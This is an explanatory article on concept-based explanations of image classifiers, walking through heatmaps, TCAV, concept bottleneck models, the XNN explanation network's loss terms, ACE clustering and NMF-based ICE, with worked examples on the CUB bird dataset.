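# Concept-based explanations extracted from inside a deep network, and whether people can learn from them

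## What are concepts extracted from a network, and what would learning from them mean?

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of a few visual properties, such as a red forehead or golden feathers, instead of the many thousands of numbers the network computes. In some methods, people choose these properties in advance and supply labels or example images for them. In others, an algorithm searches the network's internal activity for recurring patterns, called extracted concepts, without using human labels. Extracted concepts might let people check what a network relies on, and might even teach them something where the network outperforms them.

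### From a photograph to a score

An image classifier receives a photograph of a European goldfinch, a small songbird with a red face and a yellow bar on each wing, as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. These values pass through a stack of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds them up and outputs a single number, its activation. In many networks, a negative sum becomes zero. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. In a plain feed-forward network, this vector is the only information about the image that later layers receive. The last layer has one unit per class. Its outputs, called logits, are the raw scores for goldfinch, towhee and so on, and a final step turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

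Fine-grained classification means telling apart categories that look alike, which is harder than recognising a distinctive bird such as a goldfinch. Its standard test is CUB-200-2011 (CUB). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 visual attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, and the positions of 15 body parts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, so a network has about 30 training photographs per species. The species include the California, Herring, Slaty-backed and Western gulls, which most people would call seagulls.

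The attribute labels in CUB are noisy because a single crowd worker judged each image. To reduce the noise, researchers often take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same labels, so a bird whose legs are hidden is still labelled with a leg colour. Saralajew and colleagues found that the per-image and per-species labels agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs.

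When the network correctly identifies the goldfinch, the most common way to explain its answer is a heatmap, an overlay that marks the image regions that count most for the goldfinch logit. One simple method computes how much the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how far the logit falls. Either way, the heatmap might highlight the bird's head, but the viewer still has to guess whether the red colour, the shape of the bill or the edge between red and white raised the logit.

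Researchers usually describe this as a difference between "where" and "what". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50, a standard network of the time, classified as a shovel. A heatmap marks the regions behind the mistake but doesn't make it any easier to understand. Their concept-extraction method pointed to two patterns that they interpreted as dirt and ski pants, both of which often appear in photographs of people shovelling. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) still makes the same complaint about heatmaps.

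Some evidence suggests that the gap misleads people in practice. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network depended on the picture or the words. Fifty crowd workers saw heatmaps from these networks and rated how much each of the two mattered. Their ratings were right about which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

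That was a small test of two heatmap methods, and heatmaps do better when knowing where to look is enough. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background. By the third session, people who had studied one type of heatmap predicted the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for people who had seen none. Snow behind the animal is easy to spot once a heatmap points at it, but it is harder to see what distinguishes four gulls with much the same head, wing and bill.

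### Explanations that use labelled concepts

The obvious way to describe what a network responds to is to start with concepts people have already named. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for single units in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those regions with the outlines for each concept, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. If the best match scored above 0.04, they named the unit after that concept. For example, one unit might be labelled a lamp detector and another a bicycle wheel detector.

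Kim and colleagues asked a different question, namely whether a concept matters for a class. Their method, TCAV, needs a set of images that show the concept, say stripes, and a set of random images. It runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activation vectors. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, stands for "striped". Call this direction v, let f(x) be the layer's activation vector for an image x, and let h be the part of the network that turns this vector into the zebra logit. The sensitivity of the zebra logit to stripes is then the derivative of h along v:

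S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive, meaning that the zebra logit rises when the activations move slightly in the striped direction. *α-TCAV* (2026) restates the interpretation that a score near 1 means a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and 0.5 no particular influence. Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues refit the direction many times (typically 500) against different random images and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. However, experiments in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) showed that one widely used way of fitting the direction can produce arbitrary scores, because the direction that best separates two sets of images may not be the direction in which the concept varies.

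Both methods examine a finished network, whereas a concept bottleneck model has its vocabulary built in from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks on CUB that first predict 112 of the bird attributes and then predict the species from those values alone. The best version classified about 80% of test images correctly, against 82.5% for an ordinary network. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that value and see how the species prediction changes. However, someone has to annotate the attributes before training.

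All of these methods can identify only concepts that someone has labeled. Bau and colleagues note that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if the concept is missing from their dataset. For units that people had found interpretable in the lowest layer of one network, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the dataset had few names for simple shapes and textures. They accepted 71% in the highest convolutional layer, where objects and parts dominate.

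The choice of labelled dataset can also change the name a unit receives. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 units of one network with each of two image collections, and 60 of the units received very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

Bird classification offers a more direct sign that the labels leave something out. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the human attribute annotations for each photograph, and the best one identified the species about 37% of the time. Reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models on CUB are commonly above 70%. Some of that difference comes from noise in the annotations, so 37% is not a firm upper limit. But much of the information that concept bottleneck models use to tell species apart evidently doesn't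 come from the attributes people wrote down.

### Concepts without labels

If the useful distinctions lie outside the list, it makes sense to look for them in the activations, as extraction methods do. ACE, an early one, groups the activations of image segments into clusters. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) introduced XNN, a small explanation network that attaches to a layer and reduces it to a handful of numbers, from which it reproduces the original network's output. Qi, Khorram and Li avoided human concepts on purpose. They had in mind tasks such as predicting cancer at an early stage from medical images, where nobody may know which visual patterns matter but a network might still find them reliably. A doctor could then inspect the patterns and perhaps learn from them. Kim and colleagues ended their paper on TCAV with a similar hope, that a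 network with superhuman performance might help people improve their own abilities.

This is a good argument for trying, but so far it rests on an imagined case. When Qi and colleagues tested their method on people, they used gulls and types of breast cancer cell, all categories that specialists had already named. Such an experiment can show that novices learn a distinction experts know. It is much harder to test whether experts can learn one that nobody knows, because nobody can say in advance what the right answer is.

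Extraction also has the disadvantage that its concepts come without names. For the goldfinch, XNN yields two important numbers, one of which contributes about four times as much to the score as the other. People can study heatmaps for each number and name them "golden feather" and "red forehead", but someone else might look at the same heatmaps and say "wing bar". Some concepts may have no good name at all, because XNN's concepts do not always correspond to human ones, which Qi and colleagues list as a drawback of the method.

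A name that fits can mislead too. Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones the network uses to classify, so a viewer who finds a tidy set of patterns may stop looking too soon. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists spurious correlations, ambiguous meanings and uneven fidelity among the main weaknesses of models that learn unlabelled concepts during training. For example, a concept that looks like "gull with dark wings" could track the harbour behind the gull.

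Even with automatic naming, some manual inspection is necessary, according to *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025). Models trained on both images and text could propose names, but they would probably do worst in fields that their training data barely covers, which are the fields where people want unlabelled concepts.

### What counts as unusual, and what counts as learning

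The hope that extracted concepts help people with unusual classifications can refer to two kinds of case. In the first, the category is unfamiliar to the viewer. Most people have never heard of a Slaty-backed Gull, so the label means little to them, even when the network is right and an ornithologist would find the case routine. In the second, the network's output is surprising or mistaken. In the example of the astronaut and the shovel, the viewer knows both categories well but cannot see how one led to the other.

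Explanations that help people recognise unfamiliar categories may not help them predict the network's mistakes. Someone who learns to recognise a Slaty-backed Gull will agree with the network whenever it is right, but when it gets a photograph wrong, they will give the correct species and so fail to predict its answer. A study's results therefore depend on whether it scores participants against the true species or the network's predictions. Qi and colleagues used the network's predictions.

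The term "learning" is used even more loosely. Studies in this field have measured at least four abilities: recognising a concept in an image, sorting images into classes while the explanation is on the screen, predicting what the network will output for a new image (simulatability), and performing well on new images after the explanation is removed (retention). A person can have one of these abilities without having another.

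A viewer can recognize a concept easily and still be unable to use it to sort the birds. Adults of all four gull species have white heads in the breeding season, for example, so recognizing "white head" does not help tell them apart. The viewer needs concepts that differ between the species, and has to notice how they differ.

Being able to sort images with the explanation in view does not guarantee being able to predict the network's output either, because the explanation itself may show how to sort them. In the gull study, each heatmap came with a number showing its contribution to the output. A participant could in principle have grouped images with similar numbers without learning anything about gulls or the network. Colin and colleagues point out more generally that an explanation that reveals the network's answer would earn a perfect score in any test that leaves it on display.

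They therefore treat understanding as the ability to predict the classifier's outputs unaided. Participants study images together with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs on new images without explanations. The researchers divide their accuracy by that of people who studied the same images and outputs but saw no explanations. A ratio above 1 means that the explanations helped, whether or not participants liked them. The comparison group is needed because people can often guess a good classifier's output just by recognising the object. Another group sees heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case any overlay at all makes people look harder.

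Ramaswamy and colleagues measured recognition and prediction in the same study, using labelled concepts. When an explanation used eight concepts, people recognised about 72% of the concepts in each image but predicted the network's output correctly only 64.8% of the time. People who saw example images instead were correct 60.0% of the time, and individual scores varied by far more than the difference between the groups. Someone who finds the bed and the lamp in a photograph must still work out whether their weights add up to "bedroom", and extracted concepts without names are unlikely to make that easier.

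Retention is the most demanding of the four and the closest to the everyday meaning of having learned something. It can apply to sorting gulls or to predicting a network. Colin and colleagues test short-term retention by hiding the explanations during the test, but their participants spent only about five to eight minutes on the whole task. A person could remember a rule such as "snow means wolf" for that long and forget it by the next day.

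## How does an explanation network reduce a layer to a few concepts?

The goldfinch concepts "golden feather" and "red forehead" came from XNN, the explanation network of Qi and colleagues. Qi and Li presented an early version at a workshop in 2017, and the 2021 journal version improved the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The loss has a separate term for each property the designers wanted in a set of concepts, so it is fairly easy to see what each term does and what goes wrong without it.

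### A small network attached to a large one

XNN starts from a trained classifier and never changes its weights. In the bird experiments, the classifier was VGG19, a 2014 network design, fine-tuned on CUB. VGG19 has convolutional layers, which detect patterns at each position of a grid over the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. XNN's input for each photograph is a vector Z of the 4,096 activations in the first fully connected layer.

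Three layers of its own shrink this vector to 800 numbers, then to 100, and finally to about five. Qi and colleagues call each of the final numbers an x-feature and write the whole set as E(Z). A weighted sum of the x-features then estimates the logit for one class:

estimated logit = v₁E₁(Z) + v₂E₂(Z) + … + v₅E₅(Z)

The weights v₁ to v₅ are the same for every image but the x-features vary, so the product v₁E₁(Z) is the first x-feature's contribution to a particular image's score. For one photograph of a green-tailed towhee, the two main contributions were 37.2 and 28.5, and their heatmaps suggested the names "green feather" and "red crown". A contribution is negative when a pattern counts against the class.

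Most photographs need only two or three x-features. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, applied XNN to 12 bird species and counted the fewest x-features that made up at least 90% of the positive contributions in each image. The average count per image ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

Only the last step is this easy to read. The layers that turn 4,096 activations into five x-features are nonlinear and contain about 3.4 million weights, so nobody can tell from the weights what an x-feature responds to.

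Qi and colleagues trained each XNN to match the classifier's logit rather than the correct species, so if the classifier mistakes a towhee for a finch, a good XNN reproduces the mistake. They chose the logit over the probability because the probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes. For each species, they trained an XNN on 50 photographs of that bird and 8,000 of other birds, giving the 50 extra weight to offset the imbalance. They tested it on the remaining 8 to 10 photographs of the species and 2,000 others.

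### Matching the logit is not enough

The first term of the loss measures faithfulness. It is the squared difference between the estimated logit and the real one, averaged over the M training images:

L_F = (1/M) Σᵢ (v · E(Zᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here Zᵢ is the activation vector for image i, and yᵢ is the classifier's logit. Only this term ties the x-features to the classifier's decision.

This term alone allows a trivial solution. XNN can compute the logit, store it in the first x-feature, give that x-feature a weight of 1 and ignore the other four. The error is then zero, but the explanation amounts to "this is a goldfinch because its goldfinch score is high". Something similar happened when Qi and colleagues trained a network with three x-features without requiring it to reconstruct the layer. In their example, two of the x-features were almost identical, and only one made a positive contribution.

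### Rebuilding part of the layer

The second term prevents this by requiring the x-features to hold enough information to rebuild activations in Z. A second set of layers, the decoder, estimates all 4,096 activations from the five x-features. (A network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it is called an autoencoder.) A copy of the logit helps little, because two photographs can have the same goldfinch score and very different activations, and five copies help no more than one. To rebuild more of the layer, the x-features have to carry different information from one another.

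Rebuilding the whole layer would cause the opposite problem. The network uses the layer for all 200 species, and much of what the layer encodes has no bearing on goldfinches. Five numbers can't hold everything, and minimizing an ordinary reconstruction error would favor encoding whatever varies most across the photographs, perhaps the difference between sky and foliage.

Qi and colleagues therefore let XNN rebuild some units well and neglect the rest. For each unit k, they compute the mean squared reconstruction error Q_k over the training images. They then pass each error through a logarithm before averaging over the units:

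L_R = (1/4,096) Σₖ log(1 + q·Q_k)

The positive constant q controls how sharply the curve bends. For example, suppose q = 10 and there are only two units, with no averaging. If both units have a squared error of 1, the penalty is 2.40 + 2.40 = 4.80. If the squared errors are 0.01 and 1.99, the penalty is 0.10 + 3.04 = 3.14. An ordinary squared-error loss would be the same in both cases, because the total is 2, but the logarithmic penalty is lower for the uneven split.

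This happens because the curve flattens as the error grows. Its slope is 10/(1 + 10·Q_k), which is 10 when the error is zero, about 0.9 when it is 1 and below 0.5 when it is 2. Reducing a small error therefore lowers the loss more than reducing a large one by the same amount. Over training, some units end up reconstructed accurately and others hardly at all, without anyone choosing which.

Qi and colleagues call this design a Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder, where "sparse" refers to the limited number of units that the decoder reconstructs. The sparse autoencoders now common in interpretability research are sparse in a different sense, because they describe each input with a few active entries from a large dictionary.

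The reconstruction term does not include the logit. The reconstruction is directed towards goldfinches only because the same five numbers must also predict the goldfinch score. An x-feature could in principle rebuild units that respond to the background, have a weight of zero in the sum, and still lower the loss. Qi and colleagues found x-features that contributed nothing when they allowed more than five, and took this as a sign that the score for one bird depends on only a few high-level features.

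### Keeping the x-features apart

Two x-features can both help with reconstruction and still overlap heavily. The third term, called the pull-away term, discourages this. It takes the values of one x-feature over all the training images as one long vector, does the same for another x-feature, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It then squares the cosine and averages over all pairs:

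L_P = average over pairs of cos²(E_l, E_m)

A pair scores 1 if one x-feature is a multiple of the other, even a negative multiple, and 0 if the two vectors are at right angles. The full loss is L_F + β·L_R + η·L_P, where the researchers set β and η to balance the three terms. The 2017 version of the formula also penalised large weights in XNN. Without the pull-away term, several x-features might represent the same concept. But Qi and colleagues report no comparison that removes only this term, so its separate effect on the results is unknown.

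The three terms together do not determine which concepts XNN finds. Suppose one x-feature, a, stands for the golden feathers, another, b, stands for the red forehead, and the logit is a + b. If we replace these features with their sum, a + b, and their difference, a − b, and give the new features weights of 1 and 0, the estimated logit stays the same. The decoder can recover a and b from the sum and the difference, so the reconstruction need not change either. If a and b are at right angles and equally strong over the training images, the sum and the difference are also at right angles, so the pull-away term is still zero.

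Two concepts that a person could name then give the same loss as a pair made up of the logit and a leftover. The argument requires x-features that can take negative values, and real training runs may seldom produce the second pair. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that XNN has found the concepts that make the most sense to people, or the only ones that fit.

### What the extra terms cost and gain on birds

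Qi and colleagues point out that small changes in the settings can produce thousands of different explanations, more than people could ever look at. They therefore devised automatic measures and compared XNN with several alternatives.

The first alternative is a plain network that compresses the layer without having to rebuild it. The second is an ordinary autoencoder trained to match the logit as well, but to rebuild every unit equally. The third is an autoencoder trained only to rebuild the layer, without the logit. The fourth is lasso, a form of linear regression that selects a small number of the 4,096 units and predicts the logit from them. The last is a single heatmap for the logit, with no concepts.

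Qi and colleagues measure faithfulness in two ways. The first is the logit error, the average absolute difference between the estimated and the real logit. The real logit usually lies between 0 and 50. The second is how often the predicted species stays the same when they replace the real logit with the estimate and leave the logits of the other 199 species unchanged.

The other two measures use the heatmaps that show each x-feature on the photograph. Heatmap overlap starts from a table P of the correlations between the heatmaps of the n x-features. The score is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, minus √n. It is 0 if the heatmaps are uncorrelated and about 2.76 if all five are identical. The last measure, which Qi and colleagues call locality, estimates how many parts of the bird an x-feature covers. CUB marks each of 15 parts with a single point, so they assign each pixel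 to the nearest point, count pixels close to the point more heavily, and add a sixteenth "part" for everything outside the box around the bird. They then compute the entropy of the heatmap's distribution over the parts:

H = −Σₚ sₚ log sₚ

where sₚ is the share that falls on part p. An x-feature confined to one part has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over m parts has an entropy of log m. The table converts the average entropies back into numbers of parts. All figures are averages over the 200 species, and the faithfulness figures are for test images.

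| Method | Logit error | Same predicted species | Heatmap overlap | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.166 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 7.2 |
| Plain network | 0.130 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| Autoencoder that also matches the logit | 0.198 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Autoencoder that only rebuilds the layer | 4.00 | 69.3% | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.5% | 1.21 | 8.2 |
| Single heatmap | – | – | – | 13.0 |

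XNN's logit error is about a quarter higher than the plain network's, a difference that hardly matters on a scale of 0 to 50, but its x-features overlap less and cover fewer parts. If the averages came from a single species, the overlap scores would correspond to a typical correlation between heatmaps of about 0.41 for XNN and 0.52 for the plain network. XNN clearly reduces the overlap, though its concepts are still far from independent.

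The autoencoder results show why XNN needs both faithfulness and selective reconstruction. An autoencoder trained without the faithfulness term produces the x-features that overlap least, but they no longer account for the classifier's score. Combining faithfulness with ordinary reconstruction preserves the predictions, but the heatmaps overlap more and spread over more parts than XNN's.

Lasso's result suggests that a few single units can't account for the goldfinch score. On 30 randomly chosen species, Lasso's test error was 3.70 when it kept 8 units on average, 1.84 with 68 units, and still 1.03 with 232. The comparison slightly favors XNN, which can combine all 4,096 units nonlinearly, while Lasso is linear and shrinks the weights of the units it keeps. Still, explaining the score through individual units would require looking at hundreds of them.

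The faithfulness figures also need care because they are averages over all the test images. For each species, about 2,000 of these images show other birds and only 8 to 10 show that species, so the average mostly reflects how well XNN reproduces the low scores of other birds. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues provide a partial check by reporting results for the photographs of each of their 12 species. When XNN's score replaced the original one, the classifier's accuracy stayed the same for 11 species and rose for the green jay by the equivalent of one photograph. However, they used 44 to 60 photographs per species, nearly all that CUB contains, so many of them were probably training images for XNN.

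### How much the heatmap measures can show

Reviewers criticized the number of parts more than any other measure, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same group at Oregon State University. They objected that an x-feature covering seven parts does not sound like a single concept such as "red forehead", and they also doubted that concepts have to be local. The group answers that six of the 15 labelled parts are on the bird's small head, so a slightly blurred heatmap of the forehead also covers the beak and eyes.

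The heatmaps of individual units in Z, the layer XNN reads, cover 7.2 parts of the bird on average, the same as those of the x-features. Qi and colleagues conclude that XNN is close to the limit of what this layer allows, because many units already respond to several parts.

The last two columns of the table describe heatmaps of the x-features, not the x-features themselves. All of these heatmaps come from one method, ExcitationBP, which the retrospective calls "not always reliable" because such heatmaps can follow strong edges that do not affect the classification. The evidence that XNN's concepts are distinct is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are faithful.

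In one experiment, Qi and colleagues kept only the pixels that the heatmaps highlighted, filled in the rest of the image with an algorithm that guesses missing regions, and ran the classifier on the result. In the 2017 version, they kept every pixel whose heatmap value was at least 5% of the maximum. Accuracy was 84.3% with the five x-feature heatmaps, 67.4% with the single heatmap, and 88.0% on the original photographs.

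Five heatmaps can highlight a larger area than one, even with the threshold, so this result didn't necessarily mean that the x-features capture information a single heatmap misses. When Qi and colleagues kept the same number of pixels for both methods in the journal version, the difference almost disappeared. With 1,000 pixels, accuracy was 83.0% for the x-features and 82.6% for the single heatmap. With 300 pixels, it was 67.7% and 67.1%. XNN may still be more useful because it separates the evidence into several patterns, but it is only slightly better at finding the pixels that matter.

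### Rooms instead of birds

Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on ten kinds of room from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, using a similar classifier called VGG16. They had far more training images than in the bird tests, with 4,000 for each type of room and 20,000 of other rooms, but XNN was less faithful. Its logit error on test images was 1.03, against 0.87 for the plain network and 4.34 for Lasso. When XNN's estimate replaced the real logit, the predicted room stayed the same in 94.8% of cases. Changing about one prediction in 19 is a lot for a method whose main advantage is that it reproduces the classifier.

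The x-features again overlapped less than the plain network's features, with a score of 0.23 against 0.35, but they were hardly more local, covering about 15 object categories each compared with about 16 for the plain network and for the single heatmap. This is partly because the dataset has around 15 categories just for things found on a bed, so an x-feature that responds to beds also covers blankets, pillows and cushions.

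For kitchens, one x-feature highlighted cupboards and kitchenware, and another highlighted lamps. For bedrooms, one highlighted the bed, and another highlighted rectangular shapes, such as the corners of picture frames and windows. Qi and colleagues had expected the bed but not the lamps or rectangles, so a list of concepts drawn up in advance might well have left those two out. However, "lamp" and "rectangle" are the researchers' readings of heatmaps, and confirming them would require altering the lamps or frames in the images and checking whether the score changes.

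### Merged concepts

XNN also fails in ways that its loss does not correct. The clearest example is the downy woodpecker, a species in which only the male has a red spot on its head. The first x-feature highlights this spot in photographs of males, but highlights stripes on the head and body in photographs of females. A viewer who had seen only males would name the x-feature "red spot", which would be wrong for females.

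*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* explains the failure with six images of one class. Feature A appears in the first three and feature B in the other three, and either is enough to identify the class. A single x-feature that is high whenever A or B is present predicts all six scores perfectly. The pull-away term does not penalize it, because there is no second x-feature for it to overlap with. XNN can therefore represent "A or B" as one concept, and the group saw this in many of its experiments.

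The reconstruction term should discourage such a merger, since the decoder can't recover from "A or B" which of the two is in the photograph. But because of the logarithm, reconstructing a few units poorly adds little to the loss, and those units may include the ones that distinguish red spots from stripes. Mergers are also more likely because the classifier's own units often respond to several unrelated patterns, even before XNN compresses them.

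The objective lacks a term that rewards each x-feature for standing for one thing as people understand it. The retrospective describes this property as extremely hard to measure automatically, because two patterns that look different to a person may lie close together in the network's activations. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues instead had people sort the heatmaps into groups.

### Earlier layers and more classes

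XNN's performance also depends heavily on the layer it is attached to. Qi and colleagues built a version for the convolutional layers of VGG19, which still record where in the image a pattern occurs, and attached it at five depths. At the shallowest, the logit error was 10.9 on test images but only 2.6 on training images, so overfitting caused much of the test error. The test error fell as the layers got closer to the output, but even at the deepest it was 4.0, more than 20 times the error on the fully connected layer.

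Qi and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to build a faithful XNN from convolutional features alone. Their design may be part of the reason, because its convolutional filters combine activations only within a single grid position. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the error was 2.0. The x-features for the digit 4 still made sense. Two vertical strokes and a horizontal one in the middle counted as evidence for a 4, while horizontal strokes at the top and bottom counted against it.

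Each XNN explains one class or a small group of classes. Covering all of CUB took 200 XNNs with five x-features each. The first x-feature for the goldfinch has no particular relation to the first x-feature for the towhee, so someone who wants to know why the classifier preferred one to the other has to compare two separate sets of concepts. For the experiment with people, Qi and colleagues trained one XNN with seven x-features on four species of gull. They limit the number of classes because an XNN for hundreds of species would need more x-features than a person could take in.

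## How else can concepts be extracted from activations?

XNN learns its x-features with one class score in view. Most other extraction methods leave the score aside at first and look for structure in the activations themselves. They run many images, or pieces of images, through the network up to a chosen layer and stack the resulting vectors in a table A, with one row per piece and one column per unit. Then they look for a simpler description of the table:

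A ≈ U · W

In the simplest case, each row of W is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations across the units. Each row of U lists how much of each concept is in one piece of an image. The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on U and W. The 2022 review *Concept Embedding Analysis* sorted the main methods of its time into clustering and matrix factorisation. Newer methods include sparse autoencoders and methods that let a concept span several directions.

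### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time. ACE takes a trained classifier and about 50 photographs of the class, such as police vans. A simple algorithm cuts each photograph into segments of similar colour three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A coarse segment might contain a whole wheel, and a fine one a bit of asphalt. This gives 145 segments per photograph and about 7,250 for the class.

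ACE then enlarges each segment to the size the network expects, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activations at one layer. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a 2015 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared several layers and chose a late one because later layers were better at matching objects, while earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures.

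ACE then groups the activation vectors using k-means clustering. The user picks the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters barely change. This procedure aims to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. ACE treats each cluster as a concept, which people see as a set of similar-looking segments. For police vans, the clusters included tyres and the police logo. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

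Ghorbani and colleagues set K to 25 and kept only the 40 segments closest to each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. They also dropped clusters that were too rare. They kept a cluster if, for example, its segments came from more than half of the photographs or if it was very large. They arrived at these rules by trial, and other settings are just as defensible. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, starts with 10 clusters and a different layer, and lets users change both.

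Discarding segments makes ACE's concepts tidier for typical images but can lose the explanation for unusual ones. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in a single police-van photograph, which they want to remove because it has nothing to do with police vans in general. But if the network misclassified that photograph because of the grass, ACE would have thrown away the explanation.

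Each segment also belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and part of a logo. The segmentation algorithm divides the image by colour, regardless of what the network responds to. Fel and colleagues object that the grey filling can distort the activations. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, add that enlarging the segments discards their original scale. Ghorbani and colleagues count it a success that a small car window and one twice its size ended up in the same cluster. Ignoring size seems right for cars, but it would be a drawback for birds that differ mainly in bill size.

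Clustering can also split what people would regard as one concept. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents the three differently or ACE should have merged them.

### Activations as sums of parts

A small example shows what the rule of one cluster per segment costs. Take a layer with three units. Suppose that the goldfinch's red forehead corresponds to the activations (2, 0, 1) and its golden feathers to (0, 3, 0). A patch with activations (2, 6, 1) is then one part forehead and two parts feathers:

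(2, 6, 1) = 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 0)

If these two concepts were cluster centres, k-means would assign the patch to the feathers, because its squared distance from the feathers is 14, compared with 36 from the forehead, and the description of the patch would leave out the forehead.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows such mixtures. It starts from the table A alone, without knowing either concept, and searches for U and W together:

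minimise ‖A − U·W‖², with no negative entries in U or W

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the quantity to minimise is the total squared error. The usual algorithm starts with a guess, finds the best U for the current W, then the best W for that U, and repeats these two steps until the error stops falling. The user chooses the number of concepts in W.

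Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. This suits networks that set negative sums to zero, since their activations are never negative either. It also makes the result easier to picture than that of principal component analysis (PCA), a common alternative. PCA describes a patch as the average patch plus some of one direction and minus some of another, so a person has to imagine what "minus golden feathers" looks like. Excluding negative entries also rules out one of the odd solutions that XNN's loss permits, in which the sum and difference of two sensible concepts replace them. Here the difference between forehead and feathers would be (2, −3, 1), which NMF cannot use.

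*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) applied NMF to image classifiers in a method called ICE. A convolutional layer already has an activation vector for each position of a grid over the photograph, so ICE uses these vectors as the rows of A instead of cutting up the image. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, the grid normally has 7 × 7 positions, so each photograph adds 49 rows of 2,048 activations. For a new photograph, ICE keeps the concepts in W fixed and works out only the new amounts in U.

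### From concepts back to a prediction

The "invertible" in ICE's title refers to multiplying U and W to get back an estimate of the activations. This recovers the patch (2, 6, 1) exactly, but it can only approximate a patch with activations (2, 6, 2), because no mixture of the two concepts produces them. The best fit is 1.2 parts forehead and 2 parts feathers, which gives (2.4, 6, 1.2), and the remainder of (−0.4, 0, 0.8) is lost.

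ICE feeds the estimated activations through the rest of the network and compares the output with the original. If leaving out the remainder changes the goldfinch logit a lot, the concepts don't capture something the network uses to compute that logit. ACE has no comparable check because it keeps no record of the segments it discards and describes the others only by their cluster.

In networks such as ResNet50, another advantage of the last convolutional layer is that each concept has a fixed weight for each class. After this layer, the network only averages the vectors over the grid and computes a weighted sum for each class. Suppose the goldfinch logit weights the three units by 1, 0.5 and 2. One part of forehead then adds 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 to the sum, and one part of feathers adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The patch (2, 6, 1) adds 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7, the same as weighting its three activations directly.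 The result is a weighted sum like XNN's, but the concept weights are calculated from the classifier's own weights, without extra training. At earlier layers, the effect of a concept depends on the image, so ICE can only estimate an average weight.

Zhang and colleagues extracted between 5 and 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 200 CUB species. PCA reproduced the original outputs best, and NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. K-means, which they ran on the grid vectors rather than on ACE's segments, was worst. With 30 or more concepts, running the classifier on activations rebuilt with PCA or NMF lowered its accuracy by 2–5%. The test was lenient because only the top five classes were candidates.

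NMF is slightly less faithful than PCA, but Zhang and colleagues preferred it because people matched its concepts to images more reliably than PCA's in all three networks tested.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

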